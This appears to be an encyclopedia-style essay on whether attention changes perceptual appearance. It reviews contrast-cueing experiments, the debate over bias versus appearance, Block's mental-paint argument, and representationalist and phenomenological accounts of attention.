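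Sharper vision can also make performance worse. In texture tasks, observers look for a small region where short lines slant differently from those around it. They usually do best when the region lies some way from the centre of their gaze. The standard explanation is that the visual system analyses the scene through filters that are too small near the centre of gaze to register the texture well, and too large far from it.

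Yeshurun and Carrasco reported in 1998 that a cue at the region's location helped people when the region was far from the centre of gaze and hindered them when it was near the centre. This would be expected if involuntary attention makes the visual filters smaller, since those near the centre were already too small. In later experiments, people first adapted to fine patterns, which weakens the smallest filters, and the cue no longer hindered them near the centre. Voluntary attention helps at every distance, so it may make the filters larger or smaller to suit the task.

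*Attentional enhancement of spatial resolution* (Anton-Erxleben and Carrasco, 2013) connects such results with recordings from neurons. Each visual neuron responds only to things in one part of the visual field, its receptive field, and attention can change the receptive field's size and position. Finer resolution may also make experience more determinate, as Nanay's proposal requires.

The texture results are hard to explain as bias, because a mere preference for the cued location wouldn't make people worse at finding something there. They show that attention alters fairly early visual processing, but not that it alters how much contrast a patch appears to have, which is the claim critics dispute.

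### Does the cue bias the decision?

The neuroscientist Keith Schneider first argued that the flash used as a cue might itself change how a nearby patch looks. In 2006 he tested solid discs and found that cues affected apparent contrast only when the discs were barely visible. Dark and light cues also had different effects, which attention wouldn't explain. Ling and Carrasco replied a year later that black and white cues had the same effect on their striped patches.

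Schneider and Komlos (2008), in *Attention biases decisions but does not alter appearance*, raised the more serious objection that an observer who has to choose between two patches that look alike may choose the cued one because her attention is already there. They thought the question about tilt might strengthen this bias, since judging the tilt of the cued patch is easier than turning to the other one. In their experiment, the cue's effect was about the same with and without the tilt question, which suggests that the question made little difference.

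They used a simple model to show why a forced choice can't separate appearance from bias. Let Δ be the natural logarithm of the cued patch's contrast divided by the uncued patch's contrast. Let α be any boost that attention gives to the cued patch's apparent contrast, σ the amount of random variation in perception, and *C* the observer's criterion, meaning the apparent difference above which she calls the cued patch higher. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

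*P*(cued patch higher) = 1 − Φ((*C* − Δ − α) / σ)

The probability is one half when Δ = *C* − α. When a cued patch of 22 per cent contrast matched an uncued patch of 28 per cent, Δ was ln(22/28), or about −0.24. Attention may have boosted the apparent contrast by 0.24 while the criterion stayed at zero. Or attention may have given no boost and observers set the criterion at −0.24, so that they called the cued patch higher unless it looked clearly lower. Their choices would be the same in both cases.

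Schneider and Komlos therefore also asked people whether the two patches had the same contrast. For this judgement, *C* is the largest apparent difference that an observer still counts as equal, and the formula becomes:

*P*(same) = Φ((*C* − Δ − α) / σ) − Φ((−*C* − Δ − α) / σ)

This probability peaks at Δ = −α, whatever the value of *C*. The two explanations now make different predictions:

| For a cued patch of 22 per cent | Attention raises apparent contrast | The cue biases the choice |
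|---|---|---|
| Uncued patch that observers call higher half the time | 28 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Uncued patch that observers most often call the same | 28 per cent | 22 per cent |

Fourteen people made both kinds of judgement about the same displays, on separate days. When they chose the patch with the higher contrast, the cue had a clear effect at all five contrasts tested, from 15 to 35 per cent. When they judged whether the patches were the same, it had no significant effect at any contrast. In a further experiment, twelve people learned which judgement to make only after the patches had disappeared, so they couldn't have looked at the patches differently for each judgement. The cue still affected their choices at the two lowest contrasts, but again it didn't significantly affect their judgements of sameness.

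Schneider and Komlos concluded that attention doesn't alter appearance. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the probability of answering "same" changes little near its peak, so small shifts are hard to detect. But if changes in appearance had caused the whole shift in people's choices, their judgements of sameness should have shifted similarly.

### Replies and further tests

Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco reported in 2010 that cues also raised apparent contrast in judgements of sameness. Schneider answered that they had used much smaller patches, which skewed the results at low contrasts, and that the effect disappeared once he corrected for this. Anton-Erxleben and her colleagues replied that judgements of sameness can't separate appearance from bias either. The model of these judgements assumes that observers treat a difference in the cued patch's favour the same as an equal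 difference against it, and this might not hold when a patch is cued.

The experiment in which people chose the *lower* patch rules out a simple preference for the cued side, as Schneider and Komlos accept. They suggest that observers associate the cued patch with higher contrast when they make the decision, and so choose the other patch when asked for the lower one. Schneider and the philosopher Jacob Beck developed this idea in 2017. On their account, attention makes the cued patch more salient without making it look any different, and people who can't tell which patch has the higher contrast choose the more salient one. Salience and contrast are easy to confuse because higher contrast usually makes things stand out. But they are distinct, since a patch with a unique tilt stands out from its neighbours even if all of them have the same contrast.

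The salience account fits Carrasco's findings on saturation and size, because vivid and large things tend to stand out. It fits her finding on stripes less easily, since fine stripes aren't obviously more salient than broad ones. Kerzel, Schönhammer and colleagues (2011), in *Saliency Changes Appearance*, found that an item that stood out by its tilt or direction of motion appeared higher in contrast or saturation. They found no sign of the brain response that usually accompanies a shift of attention. This suggests that salience itself could change how contrast looks, but their observers also made comparisons, so Schneider could again attribute the result to how observers decided rather than to how the items looked.

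In *A three-response task reveals how attention alters decision criteria but not appearance*, Schneider and Malik (2021) let people answer "equal" instead of having to choose a patch. People tended to judge the cued patch as higher in contrast, but the effect was not significant at any of the three contrasts tested, though it came close at 30 per cent (*p* = 0.054). The cue had larger effects on people who counted only a narrow range of differences as equal (*r* = −0.54). Schneider and Malik's explanation, which they call "uncertainty stealing", is that people choose the cued patch in a disproportionate share of the cases where they are uncertain.

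This evidence is less decisive than Schneider and Malik suggest. People rarely answered "equal" in pilot tests, so participants were told to give that answer unless they were certain of a difference. Schneider and Malik also excluded ten of their thirty participants, and most of the ten seemed to be responding almost at random. The correlation is across participants, and the experiment had no trials without a cue, so it couldn't show whether the cue had narrowed anyone's criterion. The results support the claim that bias contributes to the effect, but they can't show that bias accounts for all of it.

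Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that attention raises the apparent contrast of low-contrast patches and lowers that of high-contrast ones. Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, replicated this result while telling people whether to report the higher- or lower-contrast patch only after both patches had disappeared. When people attended to a patch of 22 per cent contrast, it looked like one of 26.81 per cent, and a patch of 60 per cent looked like one of 51.66 per cent. If people took the more salient patch to have the higher contrast, attention should have raised the reported contrast of the 60 per cent patch too. The decrease is also hard to reconcile with the simple view that attention works like a boost in contrast.

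*Attentional Effects on Phenomenological Appearance* (2016) reports that a cue raised a patch's apparent contrast when people compared the patch with another, but not when they judged it by itself. This difference appeared even when they made both judgements about the same patch. The paper concludes that one object can have several appearances at once and that the unity of our experience is an illusion. It seems more likely that at least one of the judgements doesn't measure appearance accurately.

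### Measurements from the brain

Both sides have looked to the brain for evidence, because visual processing begins before people make decisions about what they see. *Cross-modal cueing of attention alters appearance and early cortical processing* (Störmer, McDonald and Hillyard, 2009) reports an experiment that replaced the flash with a sound from the left or the right, which can't interact with a patch on the screen as a flash might. Sixteen people compared a patch of 22 per cent contrast with one whose contrast varied. The varied patch matched the other at 20 per cent when the sound came from its side, and at 25 per cent when the sound came from the opposite side.

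Störmer and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. When the two patches had the same contrast, the response over the visual cortex was larger on the side of the brain that processed the cued patch, beginning about 100 milliseconds after the patches appeared. This happened only when people reported that the cued patch was higher in contrast. People with a larger difference between the two sides also chose the cued patch more often. A real increase in contrast produced extra activity in much the same region.

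These findings make it hard to attribute the whole effect to a late decision, since decision-related activity typically starts at around 250 milliseconds. But an early response could still be a response to salience, which then biases the decision. It's also unclear from recordings of neurons in the visual cortex whether attention acts like extra contrast. Early recordings from monkeys suggested that it does, but Schneider and Malik cite later ones that found other patterns, including separate neural codes for attention and contrast.

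Itthipuripat, Phangwiwat and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlie the Effects of Attention on Visual Appearance*, argue that attention affects both appearance and decisions. Twenty people compared patches at seven levels of contrast from 0 to 100 per cent. At 0 per cent there was nothing to see, so any preference for the cued side had to be bias. Itthipuripat and colleagues described the probability of choosing a patch of contrast *c* with the formula:

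*P*(*c*) = *G*ᵣ · *c*² / (*c*² + *G*꜀²) + *B*

They took an increase in *B*, which raises the whole curve, as a sign of bias, and a decrease in *G*꜀, which moves the curve to the left, as a sign that the patch looks higher in contrast. *G*ᵣ determines how far the curve rises. An early response in the visual cortex, at low to medium contrasts, was associated with the changes in apparent contrast. Slower rhythms at the back of the head, which also change with attention, were associated with bias, especially when both patches had very low or very high contrast.

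This division is plausible, but it relies on an assumption Schneider would reject. In his model, a change in the observer's criterion also moves the curve sideways, so a leftward shift doesn't prove a change in appearance. The case is stronger with the brain recordings than with the formula alone, because different neural signals accompany the two kinds of effect.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

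Recent studies have continued to find that attention increases apparent contrast. *Transient Increases to Apparent Contrast by Exogenous Attention Persist* (Huszar, Vizel and Carrasco, 2025) reports that the increase lasts when people hold a patch in visual working memory. In *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli* (2026), people watched two alternating images, and the one they attended to seemed more dominant. A cue favouring one location over another can't explain this, because both images appeared in the same place.

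*Training Under Attentional Competition* (2026) reports lasting shifts in appearance after people trained with competing stimuli. The shifts occurred even when people judged sameness, the method Schneider recommends, and extended to orientations and contrasts they hadn't trained on. This is evidence that what people attend to can affect appearance, but a lasting effect of training may have a different cause from the brief effect of a flash.

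Other new studies suggest that attention and contrast work differently. In *Spatial attention and contrast enhancement are phenomenologically similar but mechanistically distinct*, Neri (2026) varied the two independently within the same experiments and concluded that their mechanisms differ. In *Differential effects of attention and contrast on transition appearance during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Maitz and colleagues (2026) showed each eye a different image, which makes people's perception alternate between the two. Earlier research had found that attention and contrast have similar effects on these alternations, but Yilmaz and colleagues found that they have different effects on how the transitions look.

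Computer models can also reproduce the original result. In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026), an artificial neural network compared two patches, one with a fixed contrast of 0.10 and one with a contrast that varied. After a neutral cue, the patches matched when the varied patch was also at 0.10. The match fell to 0.09 when the cue favoured the varied patch and rose to 0.11 when it favoured the fixed one. The model shows how attention could shift choices in this way, but its choices are the only evidence that its "perceived contrast" changed.

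Many researchers now assume that attention changes apparent contrast, but Schneider and Malik deny it. Evidence from the brain and from judgements of sameness makes it likely that attention changes appearance to some extent, at least at low and medium contrasts. The evidence for bias is also good, so the shifts that Carrasco and colleagues measured in 2004 probably overstate how much the appearance of the patches changed.

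### Same match, different explanations

Suppose attention alters appearance, so that an attended patch of 22 per cent contrast looks like an unattended patch of 28 per cent. Attention might change what the observer experiences, so that her experience presents the attended patch as having a higher contrast than it has. Or it might change how she experiences the patch, so that her experience presents the contrast of both patches accurately but the attended one more vividly. If she treats vividness as a sign of contrast, she will match the patches in the same way. Block has used these experiments to argue for mental paint, but the matches alone don't favour his view.

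Judgements of sameness don't settle whether attention changes apparent contrast or vividness, because an observer could call two patches the same either when she experiences their contrasts as equal or when they seem equally vivid. An early response in the visual cortex doesn't settle it either, since a stronger response could represent a higher contrast or represent the same contrast more vividly. The vividness explanation is close to Beck and Schneider's. On both, people mistake something else about the attended patch for contrast, but Beck and Schneider deny that the patch looks any different.

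## Attended experience as a difference in what is experienced

When a listener attends to one note of a chord, the note may sound a little louder. The obvious explanation is that attention has changed what she hears. She may now be aware of something louder, which is a change in the object of her experience, or her experience may now present the note as louder, which is a change in its content. Either change would explain why the experience feels different. Philosophers who want to explain every effect of attention this way must find some object or property that changes whenever attention moves, even when it moves between two identical lights.

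### Louder sense-data or better-known ones

Sense-datum theorists have to look for the change in a private object, and what they should say about it depends on the dispute between James and Fechner. Fechner held that the beat of a pendulum clock sounds no louder however hard we listen to it, a remark Watzl quotes in *Can Representationism Explain How Attention Affects Appearances?*

If James is right that attention intensifies what we hear, the listener's sense-datum gets louder, or a louder one replaces it. This fits sense-datum theory, since sense-data have the properties things appear to have. But attention then changes what the listener was trying to examine, so she can't find out by attending how loud the unattended sense-datum was, even though she was directly aware of it. The two lights are harder for the theory to explain. If neither light looks brighter or larger when the observer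 attends to it, its sense-datum must gain some other property, and saying that it gains the property of being attended would only restate what the theory has to explain.

If Fechner is right, the sense-datum stays the same and the listener gets to know it better. It must have had features that she missed at first, so a sense-datum can differ from how it seems. Some theorists might welcome this, because they could say that the sense-datum of the speckled hen has a definite number of speckles that nobody has counted. But they would lose much of the theory's appeal, which was that it explained how things appear by positing something that is just as it appears. This option is also unavailable when attention changes how loud a note sounds, since the theory then requires a sense-datum with the new loudness. Where the option is available, attention changes only what the listener knows about the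 sense-datum, so the difference is no longer in what she experiences.

### Lines, squares and diamonds

To explain how attention changes experience, representationalists need a difference in content, but not private objects. *Visual Prominence and Representationalism* (Ganson and Bronner 2013) describes the common objection that people can make something more prominent by attending to it without moving their eyes, while the content of their experience stays the same.

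*Attention and Intentionalism* (Speaks 2010) explains why this objection to representationalism is harder to answer than others. Usually the objector has overlooked a property, such as the distances of Peacocke's two trees. Similarly, when the duck-rabbit drawing looks like a duck at one time and a rabbit at another, a representationalist can say that it looks duck-shaped and then rabbit-shaped.

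Speaks then imagines several vertical lines crossing a horizontal one, on a sheet of white paper large enough to fill the field of view. You attend to the point where the second vertical line crosses the horizontal one, and then, without moving your eyes, to the next crossing on the right. The two experiences are clearly different, although the lines don't seem to move and there is nothing but white around them. Speaks adds that the difference need not come from seeing one crossing in more detail, because the whole figure could be small enough to fit within the area we see most precisely, which is only about one degree across.

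In *Against Intentionalism* (2007), Bernhard Nickel gives an example of how we group things. In a grid of nine blank squares, the corners and the centre can stand out as an X, and a moment later the other four squares can stand out instead. A representationalist might say that the prominent squares look slightly closer. Nickel objects that if they looked closer while taking up the same part of the visual field, they would also have to look smaller. Speaks is inclined to think that they do look slightly smaller, and accepts the odd consequence that the experience would present an impossible grid, because the squares in a three-by-three grid can't fit together if some are smaller than others.

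Fiona Macpherson discusses Ernst Mach's example of a figure that people can see either as a square or as a diamond. Peacocke had suggested that someone who sees a square sees its symmetry about lines through the middles of its sides, while someone who sees a diamond sees its symmetry about lines through its corners. Macpherson replies that we can notice the symmetry about the corners and still see a square, for example when dotted lines join opposite corners. Speaks disagrees, because he finds that when he attends to the dotted lines, he starts to see the figure as a diamond. He thinks that all three examples depend on shifts of attention, and that representationalists should treat them alike.

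### Speaks's way out and its price

The obvious candidate for the missing property is prominence itself. Speaks gives three reasons against saying that the experience presents one crossing as prominent:

- It makes representationalism trivial. If an experience has some feature, we can't just assume that it also represents itself as having that feature.
- An experience could never be wrong about prominence, since it is hard to imagine seeming to attend to a crossing without attending to it. Nor could it ever miss a shift of attention. No other property that we perceive is like this.
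- It undercuts a main argument for representationalism, which is that when we try to examine our experiences, we find only the things around us and their properties.

Speaks suggests that representationalists should instead distinguish what it is like to see from what it is like to attend. A toothache can change someone's overall experience without changing how they see the lines, so it is no objection to a theory of seeing. Attending likewise has its own character, which isn't specifically visual, because we can also shift our attention between two voices in a duet. On this view, visual experiences with the same content can have the same visual character even when attention differs.

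The suggestion preserves representationalism about each individual sense, but many representationalists want to explain *all* phenomenal character by content, so they must also say what attending represents. It might represent the person's own visual experience, but then it seems incapable of error. Or it might represent the crossing, but vision already does that. Speaks prefers the second option and concludes that representationalists who take it must accept that the same content can affect phenomenal character differently in vision and in attention. They then can't explain phenomenal character by content alone.

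Separating the two kinds of character is plausible for the crossing lines but not for contrast. If an attended patch looks higher in contrast, the difference is plainly visual. Such effects also cast doubt on the original example, since the attended crossing might look slightly darker or larger. Ganson and Bronner likewise think that recent experiments count against earlier versions of the objection but suggest a better one.

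### Block's argument for mental paint

Block (2010), in *Attention and Mental Paint*, argues directly from changes in appearance. His main example is a display with a striped patch of 22 per cent contrast on the left and one of 28 per cent on the right. The observer keeps her eyes on a point between them. When she also attends to that point, the left patch looks lower in contrast. When she attends to the left patch, the two look the same. Block asks what explains the difference between her two experiences of the *left* patch:

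1. The left patch looks different when she attends to it.
2. Neither experience of the left patch is an illusion.
3. The patch itself hasn't changed, and neither have the light, the distance or the direction of her eyes.
4. If the two experiences attributed different contrasts to the patch, at least one of them would be an illusion.
5. So neither the properties of the patch nor the contrast that the experience attributes to it can explain why it looks different.

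This is an argument against representationalists and against *direct realists*, who think that what it is like to see something consists in being directly aware of the thing and its properties. Block concludes that both leave out mental paint, which he expects to turn out to be something in the brain.

Block uses loudness to make sense of the idea that attention can change how a patch looks without either look being wrong. Two sounds of the same intensity can differ in loudness if they differ in pitch or duration, but we don't say that one of them must be an illusion. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because our hearing keeps the apparent loudness of a sound steady as we approach it, whereas the changes due to attention occur when nothing in the world has changed. He also says that these changes don't look to him like changes in the patch, and quotes Fechner's remark that a person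 feels the increase as one in "his own conscious activity".

As stated, the argument does not rule out that experiences attribute a range of contrasts instead of an exact one. The patch might look to be between 16 and 28 per cent when unattended, and between 22 and 34 per cent when attended. The contents would differ and both would be accurate, since the patch's real contrast falls within each range. Block likes this as an account of content. But a difference of six points is easy to see, and he thinks no single look could cover everything from 22 to 34 per cent, just as nothing looks rectangular-or-circular. His final conclusion is therefore weaker than his opening one. He grants that the content may change whenever the appearance does, and argues only that the content is too vague to determine the appearance.

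### Is one of the experiences an illusion?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that neither experience is an illusion. Someone who rejects it could say that the observer sees the patch correctly only when she attends to it, or only when she doesn't. Block answers that both views treat attention as a spotlight that is either on something or off it. Brain scans suggest instead that attention raises and lowers activity by varying amounts over much of the visual field. In one study, researchers could tell from the scans which of eighteen places a person was attending to, yet some effects of attention spread across more than half the width of the display.

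Block argues that no distribution of attention is the correct one. If accurate perception required a fixed amount of attention, people talking on the phone would see nothing accurately, because the call uses up attention. If it required a place to get more attention than others, a minute difference would separate accurate perception from illusion, because many places get nearly as much attention as the place that gets the most.

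An observer compares the patches correctly when she attends to a point midway between them. Block argues that this does not single out one best place to attend, because every point on the vertical line between the patches is equally far from both. He expects the left patch to look slightly different depending on which of these points she attends to, although her comparison would be correct each time. This prediction is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tests it.

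Watzl notes that the argument has the same form as one about an inverted spectrum. Suppose that tomatoes look red to half the population and green to the other half. It would be arbitrary to say that only one half is right, and implausible that everyone is wrong about colour, but both halves can't be right, because a tomato can't be red and green all over. Block's version has the advantage of not requiring an imaginary population, since the variation happens within one person whenever she shifts her attention.

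Several philosophers have nevertheless tried to identify an illusion. According to Richard Brown's blog post, also titled *Attention and Mental Paint*, Prinz argued at a seminar that the unattended patch is the distorted one, because we get more information about what we attend to. Block answered that one could just as well say attention magnifies things. Christopher Hill disagrees with Prinz and holds that the unattended patch looks as it is, while the attended one looks higher in contrast than it is. He worries, though, that experiences would then have to get their contents from occasions when people aren't attending, which may be unusual.

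Watzl thinks attention may distort perception, because it makes what we see more useful at the expense of accuracy. In *Block's Paradox?* (*Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, 2022), Hine takes him to mean that the observer misperceives the patch both times. Hine objects that a state represents something only if it varies with that thing, which it couldn't do if it were systematically inaccurate. Block has similarly argued that perceptual states have contents only because people and their ancestors have a history of perceiving accurately.

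Attention shifts apparent contrast by only a few points, and apparent contrast still rises and falls with real contrast, so the errors are too small and regular to make the objection strong. A clock that runs a few minutes fast or slow still tells the time. A certain look might stand for 22 per cent because that is the contrast that produces it on average, across all the ways in which people ordinarily attend. Whether an experience is accurate would then depend on the patch's contrast, and nobody would have to decide which distribution of attention is correct, though many experiences would be slightly wrong.

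People can live with errors of this kind. In *Perceptual Precision*, Prettyman argues that perception succeeds when it lets us discriminate finely between properties that matter for action, even if it gets those properties wrong. A watchmaker using a magnifying glass sees the parts as larger than they are and repairs the watch better. Prettyman thinks something similar happens without a glass. People overestimate the slant of hills, perhaps because the visual system exaggerates differences between the gentle slopes they usually meet. Psychologists disagree about whether the hills look steeper or people only judge them to be steeper. Either way, the watchmaker example shows that a distorted view can be more useful than an accurate one.

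Block's claim about illusion is therefore the weakest part of his argument. He shows that it would be arbitrary to draw a line between attended and unattended perception and call everything on one side accurate, but it doesn't follow that both of the observer's experiences are accurate.

### Do Block's own examples contradict him?

Hine argues that Block concedes too much elsewhere in the same paper. One of Block's examples is an illusion that Peter Tse discovered, in which three overlapping discs are equally bright but whichever disc you attend to looks darker. All sixteen of Tse's observers reported this. Block says the illusion is no problem for representationalists, because an experience can misrepresent the disc. Hine replies that if no distribution of attention gives an accurate view, then none gives an inaccurate one either, so Block isn't entitled to call this an illusion.

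Block has a good answer to this. The discs are equal and look unequal, so the *comparison* is wrong, and we can know this without knowing which disc looks as it really is. He likewise accepts that the observer is mistaken when a 22 per cent patch and a 28 per cent patch look equal, but his argument concerns only her experience of the left patch by itself.

Hine relies more on Block's example of a picture in which a face overlaps a house. When you attend to either one, the other recedes. Block allows that representationalists can explain this, because attention here selects which things you see. Hine infers that at least some attentive perception is accurate, and that this could give people the history of accurate perception they need for their experiences to have contents at all.

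This argument defends the claim that experiences have contents, but it doesn't explain how the two experiences of the left patch differ in content. Hine is willing to grant that in cases like this one, what an experience is like may depend on more than its content. But representationalism, as a claim about supervenience, covers every experience, so a single exception would refute it. A representationalist who accepts that neither experience of the patch is an illusion still has to find a difference in content between them.

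### Salience as a represented property

Chalmers suggested that the attended light might look more salient, and Koralus's theory of tasks and questions offers an account of what salience could be. Koralus proposes that when a person focuses on something, she experiences it as belonging to the domain of a question she is trying to answer. When the proofreader focuses on a word, for example, she experiences its place as one where there might be a misprint.

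This version of salience avoids Speaks's objections to prominence. Focus can be wrong, because a person can focus on something that has nothing to do with any of their questions. The property can also exist unnoticed, since the other places on the page belong to the domain while the proofreader isn't focusing on them. The experience doesn't have to represent itself, because Koralus takes questions to be contents and not mental states. And he doesn't invent the property to save representationalism, since focus and questions already have a large role in his theory of attention.

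A sudden noise is a harder case for Koralus. A bang that makes the proofreader jump stands out sharply, but it isn't a place on the page. Koralus has to say that the proofreader's experience briefly misrepresents the bang, although hearing it stand out doesn't seem to be a mistake.

Block's objection is more general. He agrees that attended things look more salient, but they also look bigger, faster and more vividly coloured, and looking bigger isn't just looking more salient. Attended events can also seem to happen earlier. When Stelmach and Herdman had people adjust the timing of two dots until they seemed to appear together, the dot on the unattended side had to come about 40 milliseconds before the other. Salience might explain the two lights or the crossing lines, where nothing else seems to change. It can explain the contrast experiments only if, as Beck and Schneider claim, attention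 doesn't change apparent contrast.

### Looking easy to look at

Tanesini (2015), in *Spatial Attention and Perception*, proposes a property called "gaze-ability" that might also explain the changes in contrast and size. The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, as a staircase offers climbing to a creature with legs of the right length. Tanesini thinks that attended things offer the chance to look straight at them. We have to attend to a place before we can deliberately move our eyes to it, so the movement takes less effort if we are already attending there.

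In Tanesini's view, looking higher in contrast is how a patch looks when it looks easy to look at. The perceived slant of hills is a similar case. People typically estimate the slant of a five-degree hill to be about twenty degrees, and people wearing heavy backpacks give even higher estimates. Tanesini suggests that both groups correctly see how hard the hill would be for them to climb, and go wrong only when they convert that effort into degrees. In the same way, the observer correctly sees that the attended patch is easier to look at. Her experiences with and without attention present different properties, but neither is an illusion.

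The account also explains why the change doesn't look like a change in the patch. Gaze-ability is a relation between the patch and the observer, and the patch's own contrast stays the same. Some independent evidence comes from Rolfs and Carrasco, who found in 2012 that preparing to move one's eyes to a patch raises its apparent contrast, much as attending to it does.

But Tanesini has to use ease of looking to explain why attended things look higher in contrast, more widely gapped or a richer red in different experiments. For the flicker experiments, Tanesini appeals to difficulty instead, saying that a patch flickering from side to side looks faster when people attend to it because it is hard to keep one's eyes on. Since either ease or difficulty can produce an effect, the account predicts little. It also does not easily explain why attention lowers the apparent contrast of high-contrast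 patches, since attending to them should make them easier to look at too. And it would need a different affordance for a listener who shifts her attention between the voices in a duet, since she doesn't have to look at either singer.

### Content relative to a way of attending

Prettyman has also suggested that the content of perception is always relative to a way of attending. An experience of the left patch would be accurate if it presented the patch as having 22 per cent contrast when unattended, or as having 28 per cent contrast when attended, and these two contents don't conflict.

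Temperature scales show the difficulty with this. A thermometer that reads 0 degrees Celsius and one that reads 32 degrees Fahrenheit can both be right about the same icy water, because the two readings stand for the same temperature. If "28 per cent attended" and "22 per cent unattended" are both correct for exactly the same patches, the two experiences likewise attribute the same contrast in different ways. Prettyman could say instead that the experiences also present the observer's own way of attending, but then Speaks's objections to represented prominence apply.

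In *Beyond Veridicality*, Jung (2026) responds to this problem by denying that an experience's content consists only of the conditions under which it is accurate. Jung follows Wu in holding that attention selects things so that we can act on them, and concludes that content also depends on the goals guiding the person's behaviour. The experiences of the attended and unattended patches can then differ in content even if neither is an illusion.

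This reply fits the cueing experiments poorly, because the dot drew people's attention involuntarily and the change in appearance served none of their goals. Jung also uses "content" too broadly. If two experiences present the patch as exactly the same and differ only in how they prepare the observer to act, then she experiences the same thing both times, but in a different way.

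## Attended experience as a difference in how it is experienced

In *The Phenomenal Contribution of Attention*, Mitchell imagines listening twice to the opening of the Adagietto from Mahler's Fifth Symphony, which is written for strings and harp, following the strings the first time and the harp the second. The listener hears the same music both times, including the instrument she isn't following, but the two experiences are different. Mitchell thinks the listener hears the same things in a different way.

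Defenders of this position accept that attention also changes what she hears, and that the strings may well sound louder when she follows them. But they think such changes never account for the whole difference, and they have looked for cases that reveal the rest.

In one of Mitchell's cases, a woman with poor eyesight has lost her glasses. Everything looks blurry to her, but she can still attend to the object on her left. The object needn't look any sharper when she does, yet it stands out from the rest, so standing out can't consist in looking sharper. Mitchell takes a similar argument about contrast from Wu. We can attend to the dullest thing in view and ignore the most brilliant one, so standing out isn't the same as appearing highest in contrast. A representationalist could answer that an attended thing only has to appear higher in contrast than it would without attention. But the experience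 doesn't include how the thing would have looked without attention, so this doesn't explain why it stands out now.

Watzl gives a more general argument in *How attention shapes consciousness*, a post on the Brains Blog. Suppose attending to a saxophone makes it sound louder. An engineer could produce the same loudness by turning up the saxophone's microphone while the listener attends to the trumpet. Watzl thinks we could in principle copy every effect of attention on how things appear by changing the things themselves. He also thinks the listener could easily tell the two experiences apart, because hearing a loud saxophone while attending to something else is nothing like attending to the saxophone.

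A perfect copy would be hard to make, since the engineer would also have to undo whatever the listener's attention does to the sound of the trumpet. Watzl offers the case mainly as a thought experiment. It also concerns only properties that things could have whether or not anyone attended to them. Koralus's version of salience, on which something appears to belong to the question a person is trying to answer, is not such a property, and turning up a microphone couldn't produce it. So Watzl's argument doesn't rule out such content.

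### Theme, context and margin

Phenomenologists, who try to describe experience as it is for the person who has it, discussed these matters long before. Edmund Husserl, who founded the movement, held that the same thing can appear in different attentional modes. In an example from his *Ideas* (1913), a person looks at a sheet of paper on a desk. She also sees the books and pencils around it, though she hasn't turned to them. Husserl called the experience of such surroundings a halo, and thought that nobody can attend to anything without one. If she turns to a pencil, she brings it forward from the background and her whole experience changes, but it is the same pencil she already saw.

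Aron Gurwitsch, who combined Husserl's ideas with Gestalt psychology, divided the field of consciousness into three parts. The *theme* is whatever occupies us. The *thematic field* consists of the other things we are aware of that bear on the theme. The *margin* consists of things we are aware of at the same time that are irrelevant to the theme. For a student working through a geometrical proof, the theme might be the step she is on, and the thematic field would include the earlier steps and the theorem she hopes to reach. The hum of traffic and the feel of the chair would be in the margin. Relevance separates the thematic field from the margin, so the traffic stays in the margin even if it is more vivid than her memory of the earlier steps.

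Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), claimed that even the simplest perception has a figure and a ground. If you see a white patch on a plain background, the edge seems to belong to the patch, and the background seems to continue behind it. He also rejected the idea that attention works like a searchlight on things we already experience in full detail. Someone walking along a beach towards a stranded ship may at first take its masts for part of the forest behind it. When she suddenly sees them as masts, she isn't just seeing more clearly something she was already experiencing.

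Of the three accounts, Husserl's best fits the position Mitchell defends. Gurwitsch thought that singling out a note from a melody changes the note for us, because part of its character came from its place in the melody. If he is right, attending to the note changes what we hear. The walker's experience also changes in content when she sees the masts. Even the distinction between figure and ground is partly a matter of content, since it concerns which thing an edge belongs to and which thing lies in front. That distinction also doesn't always follow attention, since you can attend to the sky behind a tree while still seeing it as behind the tree.

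### Drawing something out of the background

Mitchell's own account, which he calls the Modification View, starts with what the listener hears before she attends to any particular instrument. The sounds already differ in pitch and timbre, so she doesn't hear a chaos of noise, and these contrasts let her pick out the strings. On his view, attending to the strings feels like continuously drawing them out of this field of sound for as long as she follows them. The harp remains in the background as something she could turn to next, and he thinks a vague sense of this possibility is part of what attending is like.

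If a cymbal crash seizes a listener's attention, she undergoes the selection and doesn't choose it. Mitchell thinks this feels different from choosing what to attend to, but that both cases share what it is like to be selecting one thing from a field. This is less convincing for the crash. The listener certainly hears it stand out, but it is doubtful that she also feels any drawing out. If "drawing out" means only that the crash stands out, it is just a new name for the same effect.

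He also appeals to the way we talk. We distinguish looking from seeing and listening from hearing, and we say that someone listens more closely but not that they hear more closely. He takes this as a sign that listening is hearing in a modified mode. But someone can listen for a knock at the door when nobody has knocked, and then there is no knock for them to hear attentively. Mitchell would have to say that they attentively hear the other faint sounds in the house, or the silence.

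Wu explains the manner differently. He holds that when we deliberately attend to something, it stands out because we are aware of it as the target of our attention, and that when something captures our attention, it stands out because our thoughts come to be about it. Mitchell objects that a person could keep her attention on the rightmost of four dots while thinking "that dot on the left". This isn't decisive, since she probably has to attend to the left dot a little to think about it. His better objection is that things presumably stand out for infants and many animals, who may not be aware of their own attending.

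### Centre and periphery

Watzl thinks that the parts of an experience stand in relations of centrality, which affect what the whole is like. He doesn't think that attentive experience involves a special mode. When the woman in the café listens to her friend, her experience of the voice is more central than her experience of the coffee machine. Watzl's priority structures thus show up in consciousness as an arrangement of centre and periphery. According to the University of Oslo's summary of his book *Structuring Mind*, the consequence for representationalism is that what experience is like goes beyond how the world appears.

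Responding to the post, Tom McClelland asked about someone who attends to everything equally. Her experience would have no periphery, so the feeling of attending might seem to vanish. Watzl replied that he can take as basic the relation "at least as central as", which we can write ≽. One part of an experience is then *more* central than another when

*x* ≽ *y* and not *y* ≽ *x*

A part of experience is a centre if no other part is more central. If all parts are equally central, the structure is flat and every part is a centre. Watzl says some people report something like this in meditation. He counts it as a form of attention, provided the person can also have experiences that aren't flat.

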